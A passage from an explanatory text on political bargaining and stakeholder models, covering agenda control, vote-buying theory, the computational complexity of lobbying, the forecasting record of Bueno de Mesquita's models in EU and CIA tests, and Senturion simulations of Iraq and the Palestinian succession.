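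McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, got the same kind of result from much weaker assumptions about what members want. He noted that an agenda can lead to virtually any policy, including one that every member likes less than some alternative.

The example's assumptions explain much of why real councils rarely do anything like this. Nobody in the example thinks ahead, only the chair may make proposals, and the chair decides when to stop. If any member could propose going back to 230 and 230, all three would vote for it.

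In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller used the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members' ideals in half, to work out how far a vote can move a policy. A single vote can't move a policy away from the yolk's centre by more than the circle's diameter. In the budget example, the diameter is about 59 million, which is large because the three members have quite different ideals. The yolk tends to be small in a big legislature with evenly scattered views, so reaching an extreme result takes a long series of votes, which somebody would probably notice. Feld and colleagues concluded that moving a group towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, and that plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central.

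Procedure can rule out the cycle. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) analyses bodies that vote on one dimension at a time. Under that rule, the councillors would settle on the middle position for each item, 200 for roads and 200 for schools, which is what Ada wanted. Ben and Cleo would both prefer 230 and 230, but they cannot propose the two changes together. The rule therefore shifts power from the chair to whoever decided that roads and schools would be voted on separately.

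### Changing what the argument is about

The political scientist William Riker coined the word *heresthetic* for winning by arranging the choice other people face instead of persuading them. In an essay Hudson quotes, Colin Hay lists Riker's three varieties: controlling the agenda, voting strategically, and manipulating the dimensions of the issue, which Hay thinks matters most.

Riker (1986), in *The art of political manipulation*, illustrates the idea with twelve stories. One is about the 1858 debates, in which Abraham Lincoln asked Stephen Douglas whether settlers could lawfully keep slavery out of a territory before it became a state. Douglas said yes because he needed to satisfy voters in Illinois, but the answer lost him support in the South when he ran for president two years later. Lincoln had found a question on which Douglas's supporters disagreed, and he hadn't needed to change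 anyone's view of slavery.

Anyone losing on one dimension has a reason to look for another. That includes the car maker, which faces a coalition of states that want four or seven years. It could try to get ministers to decide the start date together with, say, subsidies for factories that fit cleaner engines. If Germany cared more about the subsidies than about the date, the coalition might split.

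Changing a decision by introducing a new issue is hard to reduce to a calculation. *William H. Riker and the Invention of Heresthetic(s)* (McLean, 2002) quotes Riker as writing that politicians form the set of issues under consideration out of a "misty swamp" of possible subjects. A stakeholder model can test a new issue only after somebody has thought of it and scored every actor on it. The issue also has to catch on, and opponents can introduce issues of their own.

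### Paying for votes

A side payment can be a bribe, a campaign donation, a new road in a member's district or support on another bill. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that buying the smallest majority needed can be the most expensive way to win.

In this model, one vote buyer wants a bill to pass and makes offers to members first. A rival who wants it to fail sees those offers and then makes counteroffers. Each member takes the better deal, and both buyers know what every member wants.

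Suppose nine members are indifferent to the bill and the rival has a budget of W. The first buyer pays m of them. The rival can have the other 9 − m for next to nothing, and needs five votes in total, so it has to win back m − 4 of the members who took the first buyer's money. To make that unaffordable, the first buyer has to pay each of them just over W ÷ (m − 4), and the total comes to

m × W ÷ (m − 4)

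| Votes bought | Votes the rival must win back | Payment per vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | W | 5W |
| 6 | 2 | W/2 | 3W |
| 7 | 3 | W/3 | 2.33W |
| 8 | 4 | W/4 | 2W |
| 9 | 5 | W/5 | 1.8W |

If the first buyer has only five votes, the rival can spend its whole budget, W, on winning back any one of them, so the first buyer has to pay each of the five W. If the first buyer has all nine votes, the rival has to split its budget among five people. The difference grows with the size of the chamber. In a chamber with 99 indifferent members, a bare majority of 50 would cost 50W and the whole chamber 1.98W.

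Sometimes it is cheapest to buy only part of the chamber. Suppose four of the nine members dislike the bill, and each needs half of W to become indifferent. Buying all nine votes then costs 3.8W, while the cheapest coalition, with seven members, costs 3.33W. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out when a bare majority is cheapest and when the whole chamber is, and found that one of the conditions in the 1996 article was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and fixed the condition by adding an assumption. The error doesn't affect the arithmetic above.

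These results make a pivotal actor a less attractive target than the car-emissions table suggested. If the car maker won over Ireland, an opponent could undo that by winning Ireland back or by raising Belgium's salience from 40 to 47. The smallest change that alters a forecast is usually also the easiest to reverse, so a campaigner who expects opposition needs more support than the minimum needed to win.

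A buyer with no rival can have other reasons to pay more people than necessary. *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder, 1991) found that a buyer who can offer each legislator a different amount pays most to those who are slightly opposed. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, the buyer guards against collusion among members by making small, visible offers to a supermajority. A member who thinks the bill will pass anyway loses little by voting for it, so will sell their vote cheaply even if the bill would seriously harm them. This may partly explain why lobbying budgets are so small compared with what is at stake.

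All of this requires good information. The first buyer in Groseclose and Snyder's model has to know the rival's budget and every member's price, and a stakeholder model doesn't normally contain either. The members also have to vote as agreed, and no court will enforce the deal if the payment was illegal.

### Whether the best plan is too hard to compute

A lobby that can influence only a few voters must work out which ones to choose when several questions are up for decision. In *On Complexity of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda*, Christian, Fellows and colleagues studied how hard that is. They represented the votes as a table with a row for each voter and a column for each question, using ones for yes and zeros for no. The lobby can pick k voters and rewrite their rows however it likes, and the problem is to determine whether it can get the majority it wants in every column.

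With one question this is easy, because the lobby can pick any k of its opponents. With several, the voters who would be most useful on one question may already agree with the lobby on another. Christian and colleagues proved that the problem is hard by turning a known hard problem into a lobbying problem. The known problem is to choose k people in a network so that everyone else is linked to at least one of them. They created a voter and a question for each person in the network. The lobby is losing each person's question by one vote, and can win it by changing the votes of that person's voter or the voter of anyone linked to them. An additional question forces the lobby to choose all k voters from this group. Winning every question then requires finding k people who solve the network problem, so a fast method for the lobby would also solve the network problem quickly.

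The network problem is W[2]-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a fast general method for solving it, even when k is small. The best known approach is to try every group of k voters. There are about 75 million possible groups of five voters out of 100, and the number of possible groups of ten out of 10,000 has 34 digits. Christian and colleagues concluded that lobbying under direct democracy is "virtually impossible", even for a lobby that knows how everybody will vote.

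That conclusion is much too strong. A proof of this kind shows only that some tables are hard, and those in the proof are built to be hard. A computer can check 75 million groups quickly. The car-emissions case has ten states, so there are only 1,024 possible groups. A large electorate isn't necessarily a problem if there are few questions. With five yes-or-no questions there are at most 32 kinds of voter, and the lobby only has to decide how many of each kind to approach. *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda* examines how such features affect the difficulty and finds both easy and hard cases.

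A lobby also doesn't need the best plan, only one that works. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, describe similar doubts about *manipulation*, in which voters misreport their own preferences to get a better result. Their survey covers three kinds of evidence:

- Simple methods nearly succeed even on hard cases. Under the Borda count, where voters give more points to candidates they rank higher, one quick method may miss a way for a group to win, but finds one if the group has a single extra member.
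- The size of the group usually answers the question. Under many voting rules, a group much larger than the square root of the number of other voters can almost always change the result, and a much smaller one almost never can.
- Even random attempts work often enough to be worth repeating, under any reasonable voting rule, if every ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

The last of these assumes that votes have no pattern, which is untrue of real politics, and Faliszewski and Procaccia accepted that the question was still open. They also left out results on bribery, which is closer to lobbying and which they thought generally looks harder to compute than manipulation. But Goldberg (2010), in *complexity and elections*, quotes a review article by Faliszewski and two co-authors that extends the worry about worst cases to bribery. Computational difficulty is poor protection for a committee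 of ten or a board of twelve, where trying every combination takes almost no time. With a group that small, the harder part for a lobby is finding out what the members want and what would change their minds.

### When opponents have the same model

If both sides of a dispute use the same model, whether their efforts cancel out depends on how the group decides. Suppose the four-year and ten-year camps in the car-emissions case each hired enough lobbyists to double their effective power. The weighted mean would hardly move, from 7.39 years to 7.42, and both sides would have wasted their money. The weighted median would jump from seven years to ten, because doubling adds more to the larger camp and leaves the states in the middle with a smaller share of the power. Increasing both sides' power by the same proportion can therefore favour the side that was already stronger.

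In the vote-buying model, the buyer who moves last has a large advantage because the first buyer can't respond. With nine indifferent members, the first buyer needs 1.8 times the rival's budget to win. If each buyer can always answer the other's latest offer, neither moves last, and the larger budget wins when the members are indifferent. When the members have views of their own, a buyer they already favour can win with the smaller budget.

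The order of moves matters in agenda-setting too. Two campaigners who both know the councillors' ideal budgets can each find a proposal that beats the other's latest one, so the result depends on who may make the last proposal. A campaigner without that right can try to get the same advantage by approaching members too late for the other side to respond. Secrecy can also give this advantage, because the rival in Groseclose and Snyder's model wins votes back cheaply only because it can see who has received an offer and how large it was.

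The people being lobbied may also have the model. An Irish official who ran the car-emissions table would see that the seven-year median depends on Ireland and could ask both sides for something in return.

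## How accurate the forecasts have been

The best-known accuracy figure for a stakeholder model is 90 per cent. It comes from Stanley Feder, a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council for twenty years, who assessed the challenge model, which he calls Policon, in articles published in 1995 and 2002. In the article that introduced his newer model, Bueno de Mesquita put the number of forecasts behind the figure at more than 1,700. In *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011), he cites the same two Feder articles for a count of more than 1,200. The two counts may cover different periods. A bigger problem, as he admits, is that most of the published assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured.

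Feder counts a forecast as on target if it points in the right direction and as a bull's-eye if it is exactly right. The model was on target about 90 per cent of the time and hit the bull's-eye about 60 per cent, so roughly three forecasts in ten were right in direction but wrong in detail. How much that matters depends on how generous the assessor was. In the car-emissions case, the weighted median forecast was a delay of seven years, and the states agreed on 8.833 years. An assessor could fairly call that on target, since the states did agree to a delay of several years, or call it a miss by almost a third of the range in dispute.

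### Whether the analysts did just as well

The CIA analysts who supplied the model's scores also made forecasts, and these too were right about 90 per cent of the time. *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002) concluded that the model and the experts did equally well. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half of Feder's result. He said the analysts were exactly right only about 30 per cent of the time, half as often as the model, and that the model proved right when the two disagreed.

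If the model and the analysts were accurate equally often, and the model was right whenever they disagreed, their disagreements must have been about detail rather than direction. The model therefore added little or nothing to the analysts' sense of where a dispute was heading, but it may have made their forecasts much more precise.

Some of that precision could come from the format. *The New Nostradamus*, a magazine profile of Bueno de Mesquita, quotes Feder as saying that the CIA's ordinary analyses were vague compared with the model's forecasts, even when the analyses were right. The software has to produce a number, while an analyst writing a report can hedge, and a hedged forecast can't match the outcome exactly. In a fairer test, each analyst would mark the expected outcome on the same scale before seeing the model's forecast.

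The analysts' 90 per cent looks surprisingly high compared with the results of Green's other research. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and experience made no difference. The CIA analysts may have known their countries unusually well, Green may have picked unusually hard conflicts, or getting the direction right may have been an easy standard to meet.

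*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) also collected 99 forecasts of six conflicts from 21 game theorists. These were more accurate than forecasts from people using unaided judgement, but less accurate than those from role-play, in which people act out the parties to the dispute. The game theorists didn't use stakeholder software, so the result doesn't count directly against the challenge model. It does suggest that unaided judgement is an easy benchmark to beat.

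The magazine profile also mentions a study of 21 European Community decisions, which gave a 97 per cent probability that the forecast outcome was the actual one. This figure is presumably the result of a statistical test. It can't be the share of correct forecasts, because 20 out of 21 is 95 per cent and 21 out of 21 is 100.

### Easy questions and false alarms

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for showing how badly experts forecast politics, called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive but questioned how much it proved. A forecaster can be right 90 per cent of the time by predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix, and can predict every war by always predicting war. Tetlock also argued that beating individual experts isn't hard, since averaging their opinions often does it.

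Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, answered the first objection by listing 18 questions to which analysts had applied his models, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what the Philippines would do about American military bases, and whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed. These questions were serious, but that doesn't mean they were hard to predict. The coup could only succeed or fail, so a coin toss would have had an even chance of being right. On Philippine policy, someone who always predicted no change might have done quite well. Without knowing how often such simple rules would have been right in the CIA's cases, it is impossible to say how much of the 90 per cent was skill.

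The frequency of false alarms is harder to judge from Feder's evidence. He inferred that a leader was in danger when the forecast outcome was far from the leader's position, and he wrote that this method had allowed the CIA to foresee the collapse of several governments. Judging the method would also require knowing how many leaders looked equally vulnerable but survived.

Bueno de Mesquita ran one test of the model he published in 2011 against a rule that predicts no change. Using data from 1980, he forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year from 1981 to 2008. He used national income as a proxy for influence and left out domestic politics because he had no data on it. The no-change rule was more accurate in the 1980s, but the model was more accurate after 1990. He thinks the model forecast changes too early, and that they came only when the Cold War ended.

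That reading is generous, because if most of the changes the model forecast were towards democracy, a crude rule that every country becomes slightly more democratic each year might have shown the same pattern, being less accurate than a forecast of no change in one decade and more accurate in the next. Bueno de Mesquita also built the model long after the Cold War, when he already knew how it had ended, although he gave the model no data from after 1980.

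Forecasts published before the event are better evidence because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Bueno de Mesquita counts hundreds of these in academic journals and books, by himself and others. In a 2009 book, he predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit would fail, though he graded that forecast himself. The political scientists James Ray and Bruce Russett reviewed the published forecasts in 1996 and reported about the same accuracy as Feder did, but they could review only the forecasts that somebody had chosen to publish.

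### The European Union contest

Tetlock and Bueno de Mesquita agree that the best test is to give several models the same questions. The largest such comparison appeared in 2006 in *The European Union Decides*, a book edited by Robert Thomson and three colleagues. It covers 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. Experts who had followed the talks supplied the positions and salience scores. The researchers based clout on the voting rules. They weighted governments equally when a decision had to be unanimous and otherwise used the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a member's vote would turn a losing side into a winning one.

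The weighted mean gave the best forecasts. In the book's final chapter, Schneider and colleagues report that the exchange model did not improve on it and that models based on formal voting procedures did worst. The challenge model did only slightly better than those. In a smaller contest in 1994, it had matched or narrowly beaten the weighted mean and the exchange model. Those differences were too small to rule out chance, and Schneider and colleagues think the challenge model's result was luck.

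This result is easier to trust than most in the field because it went against the interests of some of the people who reported it. Steunenberg, a co-author of the chapter, had developed procedural models, and Stokman, an editor of the book, had helped create the exchange model.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the challenge model's poor result to the EU's habit of consensus. The model calculates who would win a series of fights, most of which may never happen in Brussels. The actors' positions fit this explanation. A single line of conflict accounts for only about a third of the variation in them, so governments have few permanent opponents.

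They also concede that the models with the best forecasts, including the weighted mean, explain little about why decisions turn out as they do. The contest also did not test whether persuading an actor to change position would have changed the outcome.

### The 2011 re-test

Bueno de Mesquita accepted that his old model had done badly in the EU, and tried his new one on the same 162 issues and nine more. The new model requires an extra score for each actor, called resolve. Thomson supplied expert estimates of resolve for the nine added issues, but there were none for the original 162, so Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor in those a resolve of 50.

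He also picked out the 37 issues with no existing EU policy to fall back on and the 111 that concerned new laws rather than amendments, because he expected more conflict on both groups. The table shows errors as a percentage of the whole scale, with equal clout for every actor. Each cell gives the median error, which half of the errors fall below, and then the average error, which a few bad misses can raise a lot.

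| Issues | New model | Weighted mean | Weighted median | Challenge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with resolve scores | 7.7 / 8.9 | 12.5 / 11.8 | 20.0 / 29.4 | 18.5 / 21.5 |
| The same 9, every resolve score set to 50 | 16.0 / 22.2 | 12.5 / 11.8 | 20.0 / 29.4 | 18.5 / 21.5 |
| 37 with no policy to fall back on | 8.2 / 16.9 | 8.6 / 19.4 | 5.0 / 19.8 | 10.0 / 29.4 |
| 111 on new laws | 12.9 / 23.4 | 14.5 / 23.8 | 20.0 / 27.9 | 20.0 / 31.1 |
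| All 162 | 12.7 / 22.8 | 14.4 / 22.5 | 20.0 / 28.2 | 20.5 / 30.2 |

The new model was clearly more accurate on the nine issues by median error. By average error, it beat the weighted mean by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance with so few issues and errors that varied by eight to ten points. The lead may also not be real if the experts scored resolve after the talks had ended, because they would already have known who had given way.

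Without the resolve scores, the new model's average error on the nine issues rose from 8.9 to 22.2, nearly twice that of the weighted mean. In the first test, all the figures were the same whether Bueno de Mesquita used equal clout or the clout scores Thomson had supplied. With resolve fixed at 50, the same choice changed the new model's median error from 16.0 to 10.1, and it is hard to explain why it mattered only then.

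Across all 162 issues, the new model and the weighted mean were almost equally accurate, and they gave identical forecasts on 63. About three-quarters of the recorded outcomes are multiples of ten, so the scale is too coarse for a difference of a point or two to mean much.

If the challenge model lost only because EU politics is cooperative, it should have done better against the weighted mean on the 37 issues with more conflict. By median error it did, with the weighted mean's lead shrinking from 6.1 points to 1.4. But by average error the lead grew from 7.7 points to 10.0. The challenge model was often close on these issues, but its misses were large. Consensus politics probably explains part of its poor record, but the model may also tend to make large errors wherever it is used.

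Bueno de Mesquita also ran a regression to find which forecast tracked the outcomes best. It selected the new model for the groups of nine, 37 and 111 issues, and the weighted mean for the full set. This supports his view that the new model suits more competitive settings. However, he chose the groups after the 2006 results were known, and even in the group of 37, the new model's average error was only 2.5 points lower than the weighted mean's.

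### Other winners

Gerald Schneider, Daniel Finke and Stefanie Bailer had already used the same 162 issues in 2010 to test a version of Nash's bargaining solution that accounts for salience. Its average error was 19.5, compared with 22.8 for Bueno de Mesquita's new model and 22.5 for the weighted mean. It also had the lowest average error under each of four EU voting procedures. Bueno de Mesquita objected that it was hard to know how important the difference was without median errors. Schneider, Finke and Bailer also found that versions of Nash's solution that ignored voting power had smaller errors but fewer exact hits than versions that included it, so the best choice depends on whether a user minds large misses more than small ones.

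Nash's solution did much worse in a comparison of models on 35 disputes about the EU's rules on national deficits and debt, which governments settled between 1997 and 2013. Its forecasts depend on what the modeller assumes will happen if talks fail. Assuming that the existing rule would stay in place gave an average error of 47.9 points, the worst of any model. Assuming that there was no fallback and failure would be a disaster for everyone reduced the error to 20.7 points. The second assumption was closer to the truth. In 1997, for instance, failure would probably have kept some countries out of the euro.

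The weighted mean also had the lowest average error in this comparison, at 18.5, followed by a procedural model at 20.0. The procedural model assumes that the Commission proposes the policy it likes best among those that enough governments would accept, and this version also treats failure as a very bad outcome. But the procedural model was closer to the outcome on 18 of the 35 issues and the weighted mean on 11, with six ties. The procedural model usually forecasts a position that some actor has taken, so it is often exactly right but has large errors when it is wrong.

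How researchers divide a negotiation into issues can also determine which model is most accurate. In 2019, Finke and Bailer studied some of the same reforms using about a third as many issues, which they merged into three broad lines of conflict. In their study, a procedural model with the existing rule as the fallback did best, but the equivalent model had an average error of 31.4 points on the 35 separate disputes.

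### How much the algorithm adds

The debt-rule disputes make it possible to roughly separate the data's contribution from the calculation's. The scale runs from 0 (the existing rule) to 100 (the most ambitious reform).

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| No change | 59.3 |
| Almost exactly 50 every time | 30.7 |
| Plain average of the positions | 20.3 |
| Average weighted by clout and salience | 18.5 |

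The model in the second row minimizes the unhappiest actor's loss, which nearly always put its forecast in the middle of the scale. Averaging the actors' positions instead cut the error by about ten points. Weighting that average by votes and salience (how much each actor cared) cut it by less than two more, and the weighted average was closer to the outcome than the plain one on 16 issues and further away on 15. Better salience scores might have helped more, since these were very crude. An actor got 1.25 if it had gone out of its way to put its view on record and 1 if it hadn't.

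The results were similar for the 162 issues. Schneider and colleagues had derived voting-power scores from the voting rules. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced these scores with equal clout for everyone, the weighted mean's average error fell slightly, from 23.7 to 22.5, so the scores seem to have made the forecasts a little worse.

The new model's gains on the nine issues also came from data as much as from theory. It used an extra set of expert scores for each actor's resolve, and without them it did worse than a simple average. Bueno de Mesquita didn't give these scores to any of the other models. A weighted mean that counted stubborn actors more heavily than flexible ones would have been a fairer comparison, and it would have shown whether the model's game of threats and bluffs added anything to the scores themselves.

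Averages are also less sensitive to bad data. Researchers tested this on the debt-rule disputes by assuming that each model was perfectly correct and then adding errors to the actors' positions. The weighted mean then missed by 3.3 points on average and the procedural model by 10.3. A model can therefore be right about how an institution works and still forecast less accurately than an average because someone has misjudged a few positions. The test didn't include the challenge model, but data errors may have hurt its forecasts too, since small changes to its inputs can turn a conflict into a stalemate.

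The researchers coded the debt-rule positions largely from official records, on a scale with steps of 25 points, and the weighted mean still did well. If rough positions are enough, a machine that reads documents should be able to make cheap forecasts of this kind without expert interviews, in places that publish what each side wants. A model that depends on resolve needs more information, because a stubborn government and a bluffing one can put the same position on record.

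### Missing cases and closed code

All the EU contests score forecasts against a final decision, so the 2006 project left out proposals that the Commission withdrew and talks that had not finished. Schneider and colleagues accept that this may have made EU politics look more consensual than it is. Leaving out these cases also favours the weighted mean, which always forecasts an agreement, and would have given no credit to a model that correctly forecast deadlock. Someone using a model during a negotiation doesn't know whether there will be an agreement.

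The CIA record covers a wide range of real decisions that analysts forecast in advance, but outsiders can't recalculate the result because they have only a sample of the questions and some overall percentages. They can't rerun the challenge model either, since its code is private and the published attempts to rebuild it don't fully reproduce its forecasts. When the model does badly, as it did in the EU, outsiders can't tell whether the theory is wrong or an arbitrary choice in the program doesn't suit the case.

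The model's author, Bueno de Mesquita, is also the public source for much of the favourable evidence. He reports the tests that his old model lost and admits that the 90 per cent figure is unclear, but he picked the issues on which the new model looks best. He wrote that the new model needed tests against other models in more varied settings. Nearly all the comparisons between models so far concern EU lawmaking, where votes have formal weights and experts can say what each government wanted. They offer little guidance on how well the models would forecast the decisions of a company board or a regulator, whose members may never state a position in public.

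## What government and company records show about steering

Advice on how to change an outcome is harder to check than a forecast, because someone has to follow the advice and the result has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Governments and companies have bought this kind of advice since the 1980s. The public record contains many recommendations but few accounts of anyone acting on them, and most claims about results come from the people who sold the models.

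The fullest account is the 2006 evaluation of Senturion at the US National Defense University, by Abdollahian and colleagues. Abdollahian was chief operating officer of Sentia Group, the company behind the software, and his co-author Brian Efird was an executive vice president there. The evaluation is therefore partly a vendor's report on its own product, though Abdollahian and his colleagues admit one clear failure.

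### Whom to isolate, empower, mobilise or ignore

Before running a simulation, a Senturion analyst groups the actors by how much influence they have and how important the issue is to them. The analyst treats each group differently.

| Influence | Importance of the issue | If they support the goal | If they oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | High | Empower them to form larger coalitions | Isolate |
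| Large | Low | Mobilise | Block |
| Small | High | Bring them into stronger coalitions | Isolate |
| Small | Low | Mobilise if necessary | Ignore |

An opponent's influence changes the advice only when the opponent cares little, in which case it determines whether they are worth any effort.

An analyst using a grid like this can overlook the actor who matters most. In the car-emissions case, Ireland has little clout and the lowest salience of the ten states, so a car maker using the grid would ignore it. But if the weighted median is the right rule, the car maker could get its full ten-year delay just by winning over Ireland. The simulation should reveal such cases, because an analyst can change an actor's position or try a new tactic, rerun the bargaining and see who moves. Abdollahian and colleagues tell users not to trust the simulation beyond about two years, since unexpected events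 become too likely.

### Iraq after the invasion

The Iraq study began in November 2002, four months before the US-led invasion, with scores from experts at two research institutes and the university. The model forecast that Saddam Hussein's government would fall quickly and that his former security forces would then lead a violent resistance, with growing support from groups that otherwise opposed one another. It also forecast that Ahmed Chalabi, an exile whom Washington had sponsored, would be an unreliable ally, and that the Shiite cleric Muqtada al-Sadr would become an active opponent.

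These forecasts hold up well, and many people disagreed with them at the time. The model failed in Europe, where it overestimated how willing governments would be to support US operations. Abdollahian and colleagues blame the data, which treated France and Germany as single actors and so left out the domestic politics that constrained their leaders. That explanation is plausible, but the failure is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the model for steering, because the model was wrong about the governments that Washington was trying to win over.

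The team briefed senior officials well before events, and the United States invaded despite the forecast of lasting resistance. The paper names no decision that changed because of the briefings. It cites favourable assessments by the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon, reported in an agency document from February 2005, but these cover the forecasts, not whether the briefings influenced decisions.

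US forces did carry out one kind of action that the analysts modelled: removing enemy leaders. After the deaths of Saddam's two sons and the capture of two senior aides, the analysts updated the simulation and found no significant difference. The paper's timeline lists three findings for the capture of Saddam himself: it would not change the predictions, it would make Shiite groups oppose the United States more vigorously, and it would solidify widespread violent opposition. Al-Sadr's militia did rise against US forces in April 2004. But continued violence would have fitted the first finding and worse violence would have fitted the other two, so only an improvement would have counted against the model.

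### Paying tribes and adding troops

The second study concerned the Iraqi election of 30 January 2005 and used expert scores collected by the end of December. At least five of the nine forecasts that the paper checks against press reports were safe predictions that something would continue, such as insurgent attacks or Kurdish support for the election. A forecast about the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund was still unresolved when the paper appeared.

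The study's proposals for raising support were more adventurous:

- *Small payments to tribal youth.* The interim prime minister, Ayad Allawi, would offer young people in the Sunni tribes a modest sum to stay neutral about the election, and would then ask their elders to support it. Elders normally decide for the whole tribe, but in the model they were only weakly committed and paid attention to what the young thought. US messaging could also influence the young.
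- *A direct approach to former members of Saddam's regime.* Allawi, with US backing, would ask the rank and file to take part. The model showed them agreeing, while more senior and better-trained members would not respond.
- *More troops.* An increase of 25 per cent would win over neutral Iraqis, and one of 50 per cent would win over some opponents as well. An increase of 75 to 100 per cent would win over neutral Iraqis but gain less support than 50 per cent. United Nations peacekeepers could get the same results with fewer soldiers.

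Nobody carried out these simulated actions. Abdollahian and colleagues thought the payments and the direct approach could have raised Sunni turnout, but without weakening the insurgency. The troop increases would hardly have been practical, because data from the end of December left only a month to send tens of thousands of soldiers.

It is odd that doubling the force would achieve less than raising it by half. A very large force might have caused resentment, but the paper gives no explanation or margin of error. The pattern could also come from the software. Senturion's steps closely resemble those of the challenge model, and in the published reconstruction of that model, the results changed sharply after small changes in the inputs.

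The troop result also seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which the continued US military presence united Sunnis and Shiites against the Americans. Both could be true, because one study measured support for the election and the other measured attitudes to the United States. Extra troops might then have both helped the election and strengthened the resistance, so a commander would have needed to see both results before deciding whether to add troops.

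The payments raise another problem, because Allawi's government would have been paying citizens to change their attitude to an election in which he was a candidate. The paper discusses only whether the plan would work.

The United States later paid Iraqis to change sides. In *The Predictioneer's Game*, a talk about his book of the same name, Bueno de Mesquita (2009) said that 60,000 to 70,000 former insurgents became defenders of American interests for ten dollars a day, when the average income was about six dollars a day. This makes the idea of small payments more believable, but it doesn't test the 2005 plan, because the later programme paid armed men to stop fighting, paid them daily, and coincided with a large increase in US troops.

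Abdollahian and colleagues also found a better strategy for insurgents from the former regime. Their simulation suggested that if these insurgents had attacked only coalition forces and their closest allies, neutral Iraqis would have felt safer and moved towards the insurgency. The insurgents didn't do this, so the researchers concede that nobody can tell whether the finding was right. Nobody can tell whether the advice to the Americans was right either.

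### The Palestinian succession

The third study, done for the Defense Intelligence Agency, was about whether Mahmoud Abbas could take over the Palestinian leadership from Yasser Arafat. According to the paper, the expert scores date from 2 November 2004, "immediately following Arafat's death", but Arafat died on 11 November, so either the date or the description must be wrong. The nine-day difference matters because the study is about how factions regroup after a leader dies.

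The model forecast that Abbas would win over his rivals within Fatah, the main Palestinian party, by sharing power with them. That largely happened within weeks. The model also indicated that the transition could turn violent if Hamas or the Al Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group close to Fatah, allied with the jailed Fatah leader Marwan Barghouti. Its results suggested that they would probably not see the opportunity. Barghouti endorsed Abbas in late November, entered the race on 1 December and withdrew on 12 December.

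Barghouti was therefore close to being a pivotal actor, and the obvious use of the study would have been to keep him out of such an alliance. The paper doesn't mention whether anyone tried. If someone did persuade him to withdraw, the forecast was right partly because of steering, and readers can't tell from the published account whether that happened.

Abdollahian and colleagues overstate the accuracy of these forecasts when they call them "uniformly accurate". In the simulation, Hamas came to back Abbas in the third of eight rounds, which together represented 10 to 14 weeks. Hamas actually boycotted the presidential election in January 2005. The paper's table of successful forecasts has no row for Hamas.

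### Intelligence agencies and the military

Before Senturion existed, the CIA used Policon, the commercial version of the challenge model, and it later built its own program, Factions. Stanley Feder, who evaluated Policon's accuracy at the agency, described both programs in an internal journal article that the CIA declassified in 1994. His is one of the few public accounts from a client. In a passage that Bueno de Mesquita quotes, Feder wrote that analysts used the models to test "what if" scenarios, which indicated how far and how quickly a situation could change and gave them a list of political factors to monitor.

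Feder's account shows that the CIA explored how outcomes might change, but not that the US government then changed any. The declassified questions don't show that either. Of the 18 that Bueno de Mesquita lists, 17 are about what somebody would do or what would happen. The other is whether the Italian government "can" fall over the indexing of wages, and even that may be only a forecast. The dates of the questions are still secret, so it is hard to match the questions with later US actions.

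An earlier official credited the model with more than forecasting. Bueno de Mesquita quotes a private 1984 letter from Charles Buffalano, then deputy director of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Buffalano wrote that the theory could predict specific policies and "ways in which they might be changed". He mentions rigorous evaluation, after the fact and in real time, but the quoted passage gives no example of a policy that changed.

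The best story of a model changing an official decision comes from Bueno de Mesquita. He says that on 21 August 2007 he briefed the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments, and that his model's results contradicted its new estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. The official who hosted him argued back fiercely, but emailed two days later to say that he had lain awake for two nights because he couldn't defend his own opinion, and would look at the question again. Later that year the council reversed its estimate and concluded that Iran had stopped trying to build a nuclear weapon.

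Bueno de Mesquita claims only that the model prompted a second look, not that the official came to believe him. Even that is uncertain, because US officials said at the time that the reversal rested on new intelligence about discussions among Iranian military officers, and the email is public only through his account. If he is right, people changed their minds because the model gave them a forecast to argue with, and it didn't have to identify a pivotal actor.

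He also had advice on North Korea. The Hoover Institution, where he was a senior fellow, republished a 2007 magazine profile reporting that a new US agreement with Pyongyang closely resembled his model's solution. North Korea would dismantle its existing weapons but keep the capability to make them, in return for a large aid package. The profile hints that his work influenced the agreement but offers no evidence that the negotiators used it. If they did, the advice failed, because North Korea tested another nuclear weapon in 2009.

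Gabbay's *Integrated Modeling of Themes, Targeting Claims and Networks in Insurgent Rhetoric* describes PORTEND, a program that a University of Washington team built with Navy money between 2013 and 2016. The Navy paid $321,750 of a planned $826,000. Like other stakeholder models, PORTEND uses expert scores for positions, salience and power. It adds a map of who influences whom and a score for how easily each person is influenced.

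The map can reveal factions. For each pair of leaders, the program compares the strength of their tie with what chance would produce:

excess tie = actual tie − (kᵢ × kⱼ) ÷ 2m

Here kᵢ and kⱼ are the total strengths of the two leaders' ties, and 2m is the sum of those totals over everybody. If two leaders have totals of 6 and 4 and the sum is 40, the tie expected by chance is 0.6. An actual tie of 2 exceeds that by 1.4, which is a reason to put them in the same faction. The program looks for the split into two groups that gives the largest total excess within groups.

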